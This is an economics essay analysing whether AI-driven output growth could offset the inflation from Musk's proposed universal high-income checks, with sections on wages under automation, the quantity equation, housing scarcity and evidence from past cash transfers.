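Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, people might still have work. Economists have known since the English economist David Ricardo wrote about trade in 1817 that a country can gain by trading with another that is better at producing everything. Each does best by specializing in what it gives up least to produce, which is its comparative advantage. The magazine Reason expects this to protect human workers from AI. It may be right that people will keep their jobs, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that those jobs will pay well.

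Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but cooking a meal takes it as long as writing 5 reports, and takes the person only as long as writing half a report. So the person should cook. Each hour she does so saves six minutes of machine time, in which the machine can write 10 reports instead of the 1 she could have written in that hour.

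So she has a job, but her employer will not pay her more for an hour of work than the cost of the six minutes of machine time that could replace it. If a machine rents for $100 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If factories then build so many machines that the rent drops to $10 an hour, she can earn at most $1 an hour.

An hour's wage still buys her two meals, because the price of a machine-cooked meal, excluding ingredients, has dropped from $5 to 50 cents. But she can afford less of whatever the machines have not made cheaper. If her room costs $800 a month, paying for it takes 80 hours of work at her old wage of $10 an hour and 800 hours at $1, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month. She would also be unemployed in practice, since the federal minimum wage is $7.25 and nobody could legally hire her for $1.

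The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo applies the same logic to a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Firms eventually automate all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some jobs that matter less to growth. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, like the six minutes of machine time in the example, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

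Wages in such an economy need not be low. A nurse could earn a good living if replacing her took a great deal of computing power that had other valuable uses. If patients insisted on a human, no amount of computing power would replace her, and the model's limit on her pay would not apply. In the past, workers became more valuable as the economy grew because growth kept requiring work that only people could do. In Restrepo's model, growth stops requiring such work, so it no longer guarantees higher wages, which depend instead on what computing power is worth.

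This is a better argument for Musk's checks than anything in the 2026 employment figures, and it applies to low-paid workers as well as the unemployed.

### Forecasts of when it could happen

Expert forecasts of when automation will happen range from the next few years to the next century. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was still far below 10 percent a year later, and the five-year period ends in May 2030. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, which veterans of the first Trump administration founded, quotes and rejects Amodei's forecast. It concludes that the net effect of AI on employment so far, if any, has probably been positive. According to TechSpot, Musk expects AI to have taken most jobs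 in a decade or two. Berger thinks the changes will take years and probably decades, and does not expect them to lead to mass unemployment.

AI researchers disagree just as much, and their answers vary widely with the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They are 69 years apart, which is a good reason not to rely on any single date. Both would probably be earlier if Grace repeated the survey now, given how fast AI has advanced since 2023.

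There is also a delay between when a machine becomes able to do a job and when it starts doing it. Copilot was cheap and useful, and every company in Raymond and Dillon's study was already a customer of the firm that sold it, but only 62 percent had bought it two and a half years after it went on sale. Replacing plumbers or nurses would take longer, because someone has to build the robots, and regulators and customers have to accept them.

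With dates this uncertain, Congress could pass a program now and have payments start when unemployment reaches, say, 8 percent. The evidence from 2026 suggests that those payments would start late. So far AI seems to have affected mainly people who were not hired, and many of them have taken worse jobs or stopped looking, so they are not counted as unemployed.

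## The claim that output will grow faster than money

In a July 2026 interview, Zanny Minton Beddoes raised the usual objection to Musk's plan, telling him, "If you just issue checks, you're going to have inflation." Musk replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services." If machines raised output by a thousand percent, he argued, the government could create a great deal of money and prices would still fall, as long as output grew faster than money. He called this "just a statement of fact," according to a transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026).

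Musk is right that the checks need not cause inflation if output grows faster than the money supply. How much money the checks would create and how fast output would grow can both be estimated.

### The quantity equation

Economists relate money to prices with the quantity equation:

MV = PY.

M is the money supply, P is the price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. V is velocity, the number of times a year people spend the average dollar on those goods and services. Both sides of the equation measure total spending on them. In 2025, the US economy produced about $31 trillion of goods and services with a money supply (M2) of around $22 trillion, so velocity was about 1.4.

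For small changes, the equation can be rewritten in growth rates:

inflation ≈ money growth + velocity growth − output growth.

If money grows 6 percent, velocity stays the same and output grows 2 percent, prices rise about 4 percent. If output grows 10 percent instead, prices fall about 4 percent. This second case is Musk's argument, and it is consistent with a respected view in economics. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of that view, held that inflation can occur only when money grows faster than output.

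A falling velocity would help Musk's case further. If AI puts many people out of work and their former income goes to the owners of the machines, spending might fall even as output rises, because wealthy owners save more of each dollar than warehouse workers do. If output rose 20 percent and velocity fell 10 percent, the government could increase the money supply by a third without raising prices. The checks would replace the spending lost when workers lost their wages. The Miami Herald interprets the plan this way and calls the payments "plumbing" that keeps money moving.

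But the equation cannot predict any of this. Johns Hopkins economist Steve Hanke called it "the truth, an identity" in an interview with Fortune (2022). It is always true because economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the money supply, which makes the two sides equal by definition. To forecast prices, they have to forecast money, velocity and output separately. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticizes Musk for reducing prices to a simple ratio. The ratio is reasonable, but it leaves out velocity, and Musk has given little reason to expect output to rise as much as his argument requires.

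### Only new money counts

The argument matters mainly for checks that the government funds with newly created money. If it taxes Ben $20,000 and sends the money to Ana, his bank balance falls by as much as hers rises, so the money supply does not change. Prices might still rise somewhat if Ana spends more of the money than Ben would have, because money would change hands more often. But output would not have to grow by nearly as much as the value of the checks to keep prices stable.

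Borrowing may or may not create new money. If a retired couple buys a government bond with their savings and the Treasury mails the proceeds to Ana, the money has again only moved. If the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys the bond, it pays with newly created money, and Ana's deposit adds to M2.

Musk seems to mean new money. He told Minton Beddoes that the government would not even need to print it, because "you create money in the database."

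### How fast output would have to grow

M2 was $23.4 trillion in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. Paying each of 270 million adults $50,000 in new money would add $13.5 trillion in the first year, an increase of 58 percent. If velocity did not change, output would also have to grow 58 percent that year to keep prices stable.

The required growth rate falls over time because the same $13.5 trillion is added to a larger money supply each year. In the second year, M2 would start at $36.9 trillion, and output would have to grow 37 percent. The table shows the growth needed for several check sizes, assuming that velocity is constant and that the checks are the only source of new money.

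| Annual check per adult | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 | 14% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 2.4 |
| $30,000 | 35% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 4.5 |
| $50,000 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 9% | 6.8 |
| $100,000 | 115% | 54% | 21% | 10% | 12.5 |

These figures understate the growth Musk's claim requires because they leave out the money banks create when they lend. A bank that makes a car loan, for example, credits the borrower's account with a new deposit. M2 grew 5.7 percent in the year to September without any universal checks. If that growth continued, output would have to grow about 63 percent in the first year of $50,000 checks to keep up with the money supply.

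The table also keeps the check at the same dollar amount for ten years, while the economy becomes several times larger. A payment of $50,000 is above the median income now, but it might look meager in an economy that produced seven times as much. If Congress raised the check in line with total spending in the economy, the money supply would grow 58 percent every year, and output would have to grow as fast.

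Velocity could make the task easier. Suppose output grew 4.3 percent, its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. For the first year's $50,000 checks to leave prices unchanged, velocity would have to fall by about a third. People would have to leave most of the money in the bank, which is unlikely if they have lost their jobs and need it for rent. At constant velocity, prices would rise 51 percent. (The growth-rate formula gives 53 percent, because it is only accurate for small changes.)

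Velocity sometimes falls. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale, and inflation stayed low. Fortune noted in its interview with Hanke that critics of the quantity theory often cite this episode, and he replied that the theory works if economists measure money properly. Much of the money the Federal Reserve created then stayed in banks' accounts with the central bank, where it did not count toward M2. Universal checks would instead go straight into people's bank accounts. The pandemic is a closer comparison because the government sent people checks. M2 grew by about a quarter in a year and velocity dropped sharply at first, but by June 2022 inflation had reached 9.1 percent. Disrupted supply was partly to blame, so the episode is not a clean test, but the initial fall in velocity did not prevent inflation.

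### How fast output is growing

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Over the three months, output grew about 1.1 percent.

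The quarter was strong, and quarterly figures vary a lot. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports estimates of 2.9 percent growth for the final quarter of 2026.

If output grew 4.3 percent a year and the velocity of money stayed constant, the M2 money supply could grow by about $1 trillion a year without raising prices. Divided among all adults, that would be $3,700 each. But M2 grew by $1.26 trillion in the year to September, so ordinary lending and government finance had already added more than that amount. M2's twelve-month growth rate also rose from 4.6 percent in February to 5.6 percent in June, according to FRED's *M2* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's database.

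Productivity has not yet surged as Musk expects either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1 percent in a year. In his scenario people would work less, so productivity would have to grow faster than output. If total hours fell 10 percent, output per hour would have to rise about 75 percent for output to grow 58 percent.

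In the official records, which begin in 1929, output grew fastest in 1942, when it rose about 19 percent as the country mobilized for war. That growth would have been enough for the first year of a $12,000 check, but not of a $30,000 one.

Musk expects robots to break that record easily. He has said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could multiply economic output by 10 or even 100. A tenfold increase would more than offset ten years of $50,000 checks, since output would need to grow only 6.8-fold to do so. But the checks could still cause inflation in the meantime. If output grew tenfold over ten years at a steady rate, it would rise 26 percent a year. Prices would be 25 percent higher after one year and 37 percent higher after three. They would return to their starting level in about the seventh year and end the decade a third below it.

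Growth would probably not be steady, either. Factories have to build robots before the robots can build much else, so most of the increase would come late in the decade, and prices would rise further in the early years than in this example. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* that Tesla has already delayed production of Optimus several times. A steady hundredfold increase over ten years would solve the problem, because output would grow 58 percent a year, the same rate as the money supply in the first year of $50,000 checks.

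Musk has also made a much smaller forecast. In September 2026 he said that AI would double the world economy (Phillips, 2026). If US output doubled in ten years, it would grow about 7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Prices would still more than triple with $50,000 checks, but with $12,000 checks they would rise only about 19 percent over the decade, or less than 2 percent a year, if banks added no money of their own. So Musk's inflation argument could work for a basic income with fairly ordinary optimism about AI, but it needs a much larger boom to work for a high income.

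### Growth with falling prices, and with rising ones

Hanke reportedly agrees that Musk's reasoning follows from the quantity theory, but he cites two periods of American history to show that growth can come with either falling or rising prices.

The closest historical precedent for Musk's forecast is the period from 1866 to 1897, when railroads, steel mills and new farmland made the economy grow quickly and consumer prices fell by roughly 40 percent. From 1897 to 1914, prices rose even though the economy kept growing quickly.

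Much of the difference came from the money supply. After the Civil War, the government withdrew some of the paper money it had issued to pay for the war. In 1879 it tied the dollar to gold, which was scarce at the time. In 1886, prospectors found a huge deposit in South Africa, and a year later inventors patented a cheaper way of extracting gold from ore. Finds in the Yukon and Alaska followed in the 1890s. By the end of that decade the money supply was growing faster, and prices rose even though the country was producing more every year.

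Musk rarely defends his premise that output will grow faster than money. In late 2025, he said AI would probably cause deflation because the government "won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, Fortune (2026) reports. This is not true of modern dollars, as Musk's own remark about the database makes clear, though it would have been a reasonable claim in 1880, when more money required more gold. If output rose tenfold, Congress and the Federal Reserve could increase the money supply tenfold or more.

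Musk's prediction is partly about what politicians will do. Robots might increase output enormously, but a Congress that had promised everyone a high income would face constant pressure to increase the checks. Musk's April post sets no limit on their size. A rule that tied new money to output already produced would make his promise of no inflation much more believable, though the first checks would be small.

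### Musk's forecast of deflation

Musk warned in April that prices would fall without the checks. In June 2026, during a discussion on X about government oversight of AI, he predicted that "we will desperately be fighting deflation," Mullick and the Miami Herald report. A month later he told Minton Beddoes that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation." The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* attributes this prediction to his belief that machines will provide an endless supply of goods and services.

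Many people who disagree with Musk about the checks accept part of this claim. Reason, which opposes the checks, considers him "almost certainly right" that AI will push prices down. Rick Rieder, an executive at the investment firm BlackRock, expects AI to lower unit costs and raise output, according to the Miami Herald. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks personal AI agents could shop around and negotiate for their owners, forcing companies to compete harder on price (Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*).

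Siegel calls this effect disinflationary, which is a much weaker claim than Musk's. Consumer prices were rising 3.4 percent a year when Barrington wrote about Musk's plan in September 2026. Even if AI lowered that rate by two percentage points, which would be a great success for the technology, prices would still rise 1.4 percent a year.

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla comes closer to Musk's view. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Khosla has predicted five years of rapid productivity growth and cost cutting, followed by a "deflationary decade." On that schedule, deflation would start in the 2030s.

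So far, AI may be raising prices instead of lowering them. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that building data centers is pushing up prices across the economy, as Neely (2026) recounts in *AI was sold as a deflation machine*. Musk's long-run forecast could still be right, since companies have to buy land, power equipment and chips before AI can produce anything with them. But the risk of higher prices in the meantime is a reason not to send out large checks early.

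### What a central bank would do about falling prices

Central banks already have ways to respond if prices start to fall. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation, so it would normally act well before inflation reached zero. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it lowers that rate, mortgages and business loans become cheaper, people borrow and spend more, and banks create deposits as they lend. *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?*, a monetarist article from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, objects that central bankers have spent decades watching interest rates while ignoring the money supply. Musk shares the monetarists' focus on the money supply, though a monetarist would worry about checks that increased M2 by 58 percent in a year.

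Interest rates cannot go far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. If a rate near zero is not enough, a central bank can buy bonds to bring down long-term rates, as the Bank of Japan did for years while prices there stagnated or fell. Bond buying works poorly when companies and households do not want to borrow.

Checks are a serious option at that point. In 1969, Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping newly printed money on a town, and economists still call such payments "helicopter money." In 2002, Ben Bernanke, who later led the Federal Reserve, suggested that a government facing deflation could cut taxes while the central bank created the money to cover the cost. He was confident that a determined government could always end deflation. Universal checks would work much like his tax cut but also reach people who owe no tax. If AI did cause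 deep deflation while millions lost their wages, Musk's proposal would be close to a remedy that mainstream economists have discussed for decades.

A payment meant to stabilize prices has to change with the economy, but people who live on it need it to be steady. If the government creates just enough money each year to keep prices stable, and no new money comes from anywhere else, it can issue $4.7 trillion, or about $17,000 for each adult, in a year when output grows 20 percent. If growth slows to 5 percent the next year, it can issue only $1.4 trillion, or about $5,200 each. Someone with no other income would lose 70 percent of it even though the economy was still growing. If Congress refused to cut the payment, it would create too much money and prices would rise.

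A government could avoid this by funding two programs separately. Taxes could fund a steady income, and the Federal Reserve could add a bonus from new money in years when prices were falling. But taxes would have to cover most of a high income, which Musk hopes to avoid.

It is also unclear whether the government should always prevent falling prices. The monetary economist George Selgin has argued that prices ought to fall when productivity rises, because goods have become cheaper to make. A worker whose wage stays at $1,000 a week is better off if prices drop 5 percent. In the early 1930s, by contrast, prices fell because spending collapsed and factories closed. Musk forecasts the more benign kind of deflation, caused by abundance, but he also expects most people to lose their wages, and cheaper goods are little help to someone with no income. Falling prices would also make existing debts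 harder to repay, including the government's.

Deflation alone would therefore not justify paying everyone a high income. If people had other income, the Federal Reserve could deal with falling prices in the usual ways. People without other income would need support whether prices were rising or falling.

### Whether money would stop mattering

Musk even expects money to lose its purpose. He told Peter Diamandis in June 2026 that AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans," Rogelberg reports. He told Minton Beddoes that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and that nobody will need money to get these if robots provide more than anyone could consume. He conceded that people will need it "between now and then."

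Musk's conclusion follows if everything people want becomes free, as air is, because there is enough for everyone. But some things would stay scarce for a long time, and he named two of them in the same interview: electricity and chips. He said both limit AI, with power and cooling the tighter limit at present. As long as that is true, a megawatt that runs a data center cannot also run a robot factory, and somebody has to choose between them. Prices are one way of choosing. A government or a very capable AI could choose instead, but that would mean rationing rather than unlimited abundance.

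People may also want more as machines become able to do more. Musk told Minton Beddoes that he plans to launch SpaceX's largest rocket more than once an hour and to spend heavily on bases on the Moon and Mars. Few people have ambitions that expensive, but his illustrate why it may be impossible to produce enough to satisfy everyone.

Because AI is expensive, Hanke doubts it will cause mass layoffs and thinks it will not remove the need for money, TechSpot reports. But the cost of AI has been falling fast. Khosla replied on X that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance," Lichtenberg reports. Even if robots could make enough for everyone, their owners could still charge for it.

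Musk's forecast of deflation is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that money will become irrelevant. Falling prices make money more valuable because each dollar buys more. If prices fell 5 percent a year for ten years, $100,000 in a checking account would buy as much at the end as $167,000 buys today. Until everything became free, deflation would reward people who saved for retirement, which Musk has told people not to bother doing.

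## Why prices may rise even if total output soars

Musk's inflation forecast is about average prices. If robots made food, furniture and cars ten times more plentiful, the average price could fall a long way even while rents doubled. Pratyush Rai, the software executive who answered Musk's April post, objected that if everyone gets a large check, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle," according to Fox Business.

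The economist Peter Earle argues more generally in The American Spectator that people pay the prices of particular things, not an average price, and that AI will increase the supply of some things much faster than others. He expects software, shipping and standard factory goods to get cheaper, but AI "will not make land in Tokyo or Manhattan more abundant."

Earle adds that the effects of new money depend on where it enters the economy. When a central bank creates money to buy bonds, investors get it first, and the prices of shares and property tend to rise. Universal checks would go to households first, so rents and the prices of groceries and used cars would probably rise first. Earle also worries that steady money creation holds interest rates down and leads companies to start projects that later fail. That risk is greater when the money enters through banks and bond markets than when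 it goes directly to households.

### Ten times the goods and the same number of homes

Suppose the average household spends $50,000 a year: $15,000 on rent and $35,000 on goods that robots can make, at $1 a unit. Nobody can build more homes, and households as a whole always spend 30 percent of their money on housing. The government then sends each household $50,000 in newly created money, which doubles total spending, and robots increase the output of goods tenfold. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

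| | Yearly rent | Price of a unit of goods | Cost of what the household bought at the start | Goods that $50,000 buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $15,000 | $1.00 | $50,000 | 50,000 units |
| Checks only | $30,000 | $2.00 | $100,000 | 25,000 units |
| Robots only | $15,000 | $0.10 | $18,500 | 500,000 units |
| Checks and robots | $30,000 | $0.20 | $37,000 | 250,000 units |

After both changes, the household's original purchases would cost 26 percent less. Musk would be right that there was no inflation, even though people had bid up the price of housing, as Rai argues. A $50,000 check would buy five times as many goods as it did at the start, but only half as much housing.

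The price increase would also vary between households. For a poorer household that started with $25,000 and spent $15,000 of it on rent, the same purchases would now cost $32,000, an increase of 28 percent. It would still be much better off, because it would have $75,000 to spend. Rai is right that everyone would compete for the same houses, but they would do so on more equal terms. A household with $100,000 used to have four times as much money as this one, and after the checks it would have only twice as much.

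These results depend on the assumption that people keep spending 70 percent of their money on goods. Song (2026) analyzes a similar economy in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* and finds that automation raises the rent on a scarce good only if people spend less in total on automated goods. If goods become 90 percent cheaper and people buy ten times as many, they spend as much as before, and rents do not change. If they buy only five times as many, they have money left over and use some of it to bid for homes.

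In the example, suppose people soon had most of the goods they wanted and spent half their money on housing. Rent would rise to $50,000, as much as the entire check. The household's original purchases would cost $55,000, 10 percent more than at the start, even though robots were producing ten times as much.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that people will run out of things to buy from machines. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia, who might have predicted that automation would give people all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could use, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new manufactured things to want, and the share they spent on singers stayed tiny. If AI keeps inventing products as attractive as a drug that slows aging, rents would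 rise less than in the example. Trammell thinks this is more likely, though he said either outcome was possible.

### Penthouses and human attention

Musk has answered a version of Rai's objection. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* recounts that an X user asked him, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" and that he replied by promising a penthouse for everyone. Robots might well build everyone a large apartment with a terrace, but a tower has only one top floor, and part of what a penthouse buyer pays for is being above everyone else.

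Economists call such things positional goods, because their value depends on other people not having them. Robot tutors could give every child a better education than the best schools offer now, but the most selective university still could not admit them all.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment on exclusivity in the same interview with Patel. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay, in real money, for an art print. When the print was the only copy, people valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human-made print, but the number of copies didn't affect what they offered for the AI-made one. This suggests that people would still compete for human-made prints even if robots could make unlimited prints.

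Semafor expects people to invent new scarce things to value, citing NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that sold for huge sums in 2021. They probably will, but this is a weak objection to the checks because people don't need NFTs. Scarce housing is a more serious problem because everyone needs somewhere to live.

Scarce labor is another reason prices may rise. In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why theaters and orchestras were always short of money. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has risen many times over. Musicians could have taken jobs in industries where machines had raised output and wages, so orchestras had to pay more to keep them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why child care and nursing have become expensive while televisions have become cheap.

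Suppose a carpenter makes 10 chairs a day and a barber gives 10 haircuts, each selling for $20. Ignoring the cost of materials, both earn $200 a day. New tools then let the carpenter make 40 chairs a day, and the price of a chair drops to $10, so the carpenter now earns $400 a day. The barber will eventually want to make chairs too, unless the price of a haircut rises to $40.

Full automation could reverse this effect. If robots made all the chairs, carpentry shops would no longer compete with barbershops for workers, and some former carpenters would start cutting hair, which would lower the price of a haircut. But a large check would push the price back up, because people who already received $50,000 a year without working would want higher pay to cut hair or work night shifts in a hospital. The price of human care might then depend more on the size of the check than on what robots can do.

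In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects scarcity to move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. If he is right, a high income would buy plenty of medicine, but a doctor's time could stay expensive.

### The landowner's share

In his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*, the American journalist Henry George blamed land ownership for the poverty in a country that was getting rich from railroads and factories. As a city becomes more productive, more people want to live and work there, but nobody can make more land. Landowners can therefore charge higher rents and take much of the gain without producing anything. Dramé argues that they could absorb part of Musk's proposed checks in the same way. He does not think this defeats the case for paying people. George himself wanted to give every citizen a dividend from rising land values.

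In the two-good economy, property owners collect 30 cents of every dollar the government sends out, or 50 cents if people spend half their money on housing. About two-thirds of American households own their homes and would in effect pay the higher rent to themselves, so renters would lose. In Song's model, a person's share of a scarce good is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset. If the two weights are equal, someone with an average income and no land gets only half the average amount of housing.

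Landlords could take the whole check only if tenants had nowhere else to go. In George's time, most people had to live close to their work. An apartment in San Francisco costs more than one in rural Ohio largely because San Francisco has better-paid jobs, but someone who lived on a federal check would not need one of those jobs and could move to Ohio. Universal checks might therefore reduce demand for land in some expensive cities and raise it in pleasant, cheap places. This would not help people who want to stay near their families, and land by the ocean would probably still get more expensive.

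In this example, the government funds the checks with newly created money. If taxes funded them instead, total spending would change much less, and so would the average rent. Widerquist expects the government to eventually have to reduce wealthier people's spending to offset what recipients spend, and considers taxes the best way to do it.

### Could robots build the homes?

The table holds the number of homes fixed, but robots might be very good at building more. How much this would help depends on how much of a home's price comes from construction rather than from land or the difficulty of getting a permit.

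If robots cut construction costs by 90 percent, a small-town house that sells for $300,000, including $40,000 for the lot, would cost $66,000. A house in an expensive city that sells for $1.5 million, including $1.2 million for the lot, would still cost $1.23 million. Cheap robot labor would help people willing to live in the small town a lot, but it would do very little for people who want to live in the city.

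The city could change that by permitting a developer to replace the house with 20 apartments. Each apartment's share of the land would cost $60,000 at the lot's old price. The permit would raise that price, so buyers would not save quite that much, but each would still pay far less than $1.2 million for land.

Most research on housing blames local rules for a good part of the shortage. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argues that homes are most expensive where land-use controls most restrict new construction. According to Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026), economists at the listings company Realtor.com estimate the national shortage at 4 to 10 million homes. Briefs predicts that a universal high income would only intensify bidding for existing homes.

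Some economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco dispute the role of permits. The San Francisco Fed's *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand* (2026) compares 321 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. Where average income grew one percentage point faster, house prices also tended to grow about one point faster, but the number of homes did not. The number of homes followed population instead, and it grew faster than population in about 85 percent of the areas, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. The paper's explanation is that people who get richer mostly want better homes in better places rather than additional ones. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2026) conclude in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* that relaxing building rules may not make housing more affordable.

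If that relationship held for Musk's checks, doubling everyone's income would roughly double house prices, as it doubles rents in the example. But a difference between cities doesn't reliably predict the effect of a national payment. San Francisco's highly paid workers were bidding for homes in one area, whereas checks would raise incomes everywhere. And if people mainly want better homes, robots could renovate the ones they have.

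The housing analyst Kevin Erdmann rejects this finding in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed* (GIGO is short for "garbage in, garbage out"). One reason to doubt it is that limits on construction could raise both house prices and average incomes. If a city blocks new housing, poorer families leave, and the average income of those who remain goes up.

The price of land cannot settle the question either. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in the standard economic model, land's share of a home's value does not show whether rules are holding back supply. The $1.2 million lot might be expensive because of zoning or because many rich people want to live there. If the cause is zoning, robots could make city housing much cheaper as soon as the city allowed more building. If it is demand from rich people, the homes would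 get better but the location would stay expensive.

Energy is probably an easier problem than housing, since robots could put solar panels on land that few people want to live on. Even if energy or computing power stays scarce, it may not stay expensive. Song shows that the owners of a scarce input may eventually earn almost nothing from it if machines keep getting more work out of each unit. But they keep earning a lot if output has a firm limit and demand keeps reaching it. Computer chips have so far looked more like the second case. Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, although newer chips were much better and the world had far more computing power.

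### If the checks go out before the robots arrive

The government could start mailing checks within months, but the robots would take years to arrive. The second row of the table shows the period in between, when there is twice as much money but no extra goods, so all prices double. Someone who lives on a $50,000 check and rents a typical home has $20,000 left after rent. That buys 10,000 units of goods, less than a third of what the average household bought at the start. Once the robots arrive, the same $20,000 buys 100,000 units.

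Some economists who study growth expect a long wait before AI makes output grow much faster. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can do a huge calculation in an instant, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Output cannot grow much faster until machines take over nearly all the slow steps. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's work for the forecast in its title.

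Jones and Chris Tonetti, a fellow economist at Stanford, attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But their simulations suggest that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Many AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. The weak-link argument is a good reason to expect some delay, but the simulations' dates are much less certain, and could be far too late if AI soon learns to do the slow steps as well.

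The worst case for Musk's plan would be AI that replaced many workers without adding much to output. If a company replaces a programmer who costs $100,000 a year with software that costs $95,000, it saves $5,000, far too little to pay the programmer a high income. If the software costs $2,000, the company saves $98,000. Trammell told Patel that the first situation is possible but unlikely to last, because technology good enough to replace huge numbers of people would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas was more worried about a slow decline. Telephone companies gradually automated their operators' jobs from about 1920 to 1940, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work.

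Other shortages can also raise prices before the robots arrive. The Economic Policy Institute's *Taking affordability seriously* estimates that the rise in oil prices after the United States bombed Iran in 2026 will add at least 1.5 percentage points to inflation over six to twelve months.

### What happened to prices after large cash payments

The three rounds of pandemic checks totaled up to $3,200 per adult and came alongside larger unemployment benefits and aid to businesses. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Liu and Rivera-Reyes, 2022) estimates that this support as a whole may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. The paper compared the United States with Canada and eight European countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Distinguishing home-grown inflation from global inflation*. Those countries had similar supply problems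 but spent less on relief, so the gap between their inflation and America's gives a rough idea of how much the extra spending raised prices.

Economists still disagreed in 2022 about how much the relief had contributed to inflation. *Andrew Yang says stimulus checks aren't to blame for record-high inflation* (Gordon, 2022) quotes Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, who blamed American policy because "no other countries sent out checks on the scale that we did." Austan Goolsbee, another former Obama adviser, saw a global problem. In March 2022, inflation was 8.5 percent in the United States and 7.5 percent in the European Union, which had not sent out checks of that size. These similar rates may have had different causes, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just driven up energy prices, especially in Europe. The 3-point estimate covers the period before the invasion.

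Yang argued that the checks could not be causing inflation, because it was still rising long after people had spent most of the money. This argument is weak, because the shop that receives the money pays its workers and suppliers, who spend it again. A better defense comes from the San Francisco Fed economists themselves, who thought that without the relief the economy might have fallen into deflation, which would have been harder to deal with.

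An annual $50,000 check would be more than 15 times the three pandemic payments combined. But multiplying the 3 points by 15 would be meaningless, because supply was disrupted during the pandemic, whereas Musk expects production to boom.

In Kenya, large payments had almost no effect on prices. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages with about 300,000 people, where the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households roughly $1,000 each, or about three-quarters of a recipient household's yearly spending. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded the charity. The researchers randomly chose which villages would get the money. They also randomly chose which groups of villages would have many recipients and which would have few, to measure effects on the neighbors. At the program's peak, a year's payments came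 to about 16 percent of the treated area's economic output.

The researchers collected more than 320,000 prices for 70 products. On average, the payments raised prices by 0.1 percent. Even in the month when the most money reached the area around a market, prices rose only about 0.4 percent. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more, mostly because they were earning more. Each dollar given away raised local output by about $2.50.

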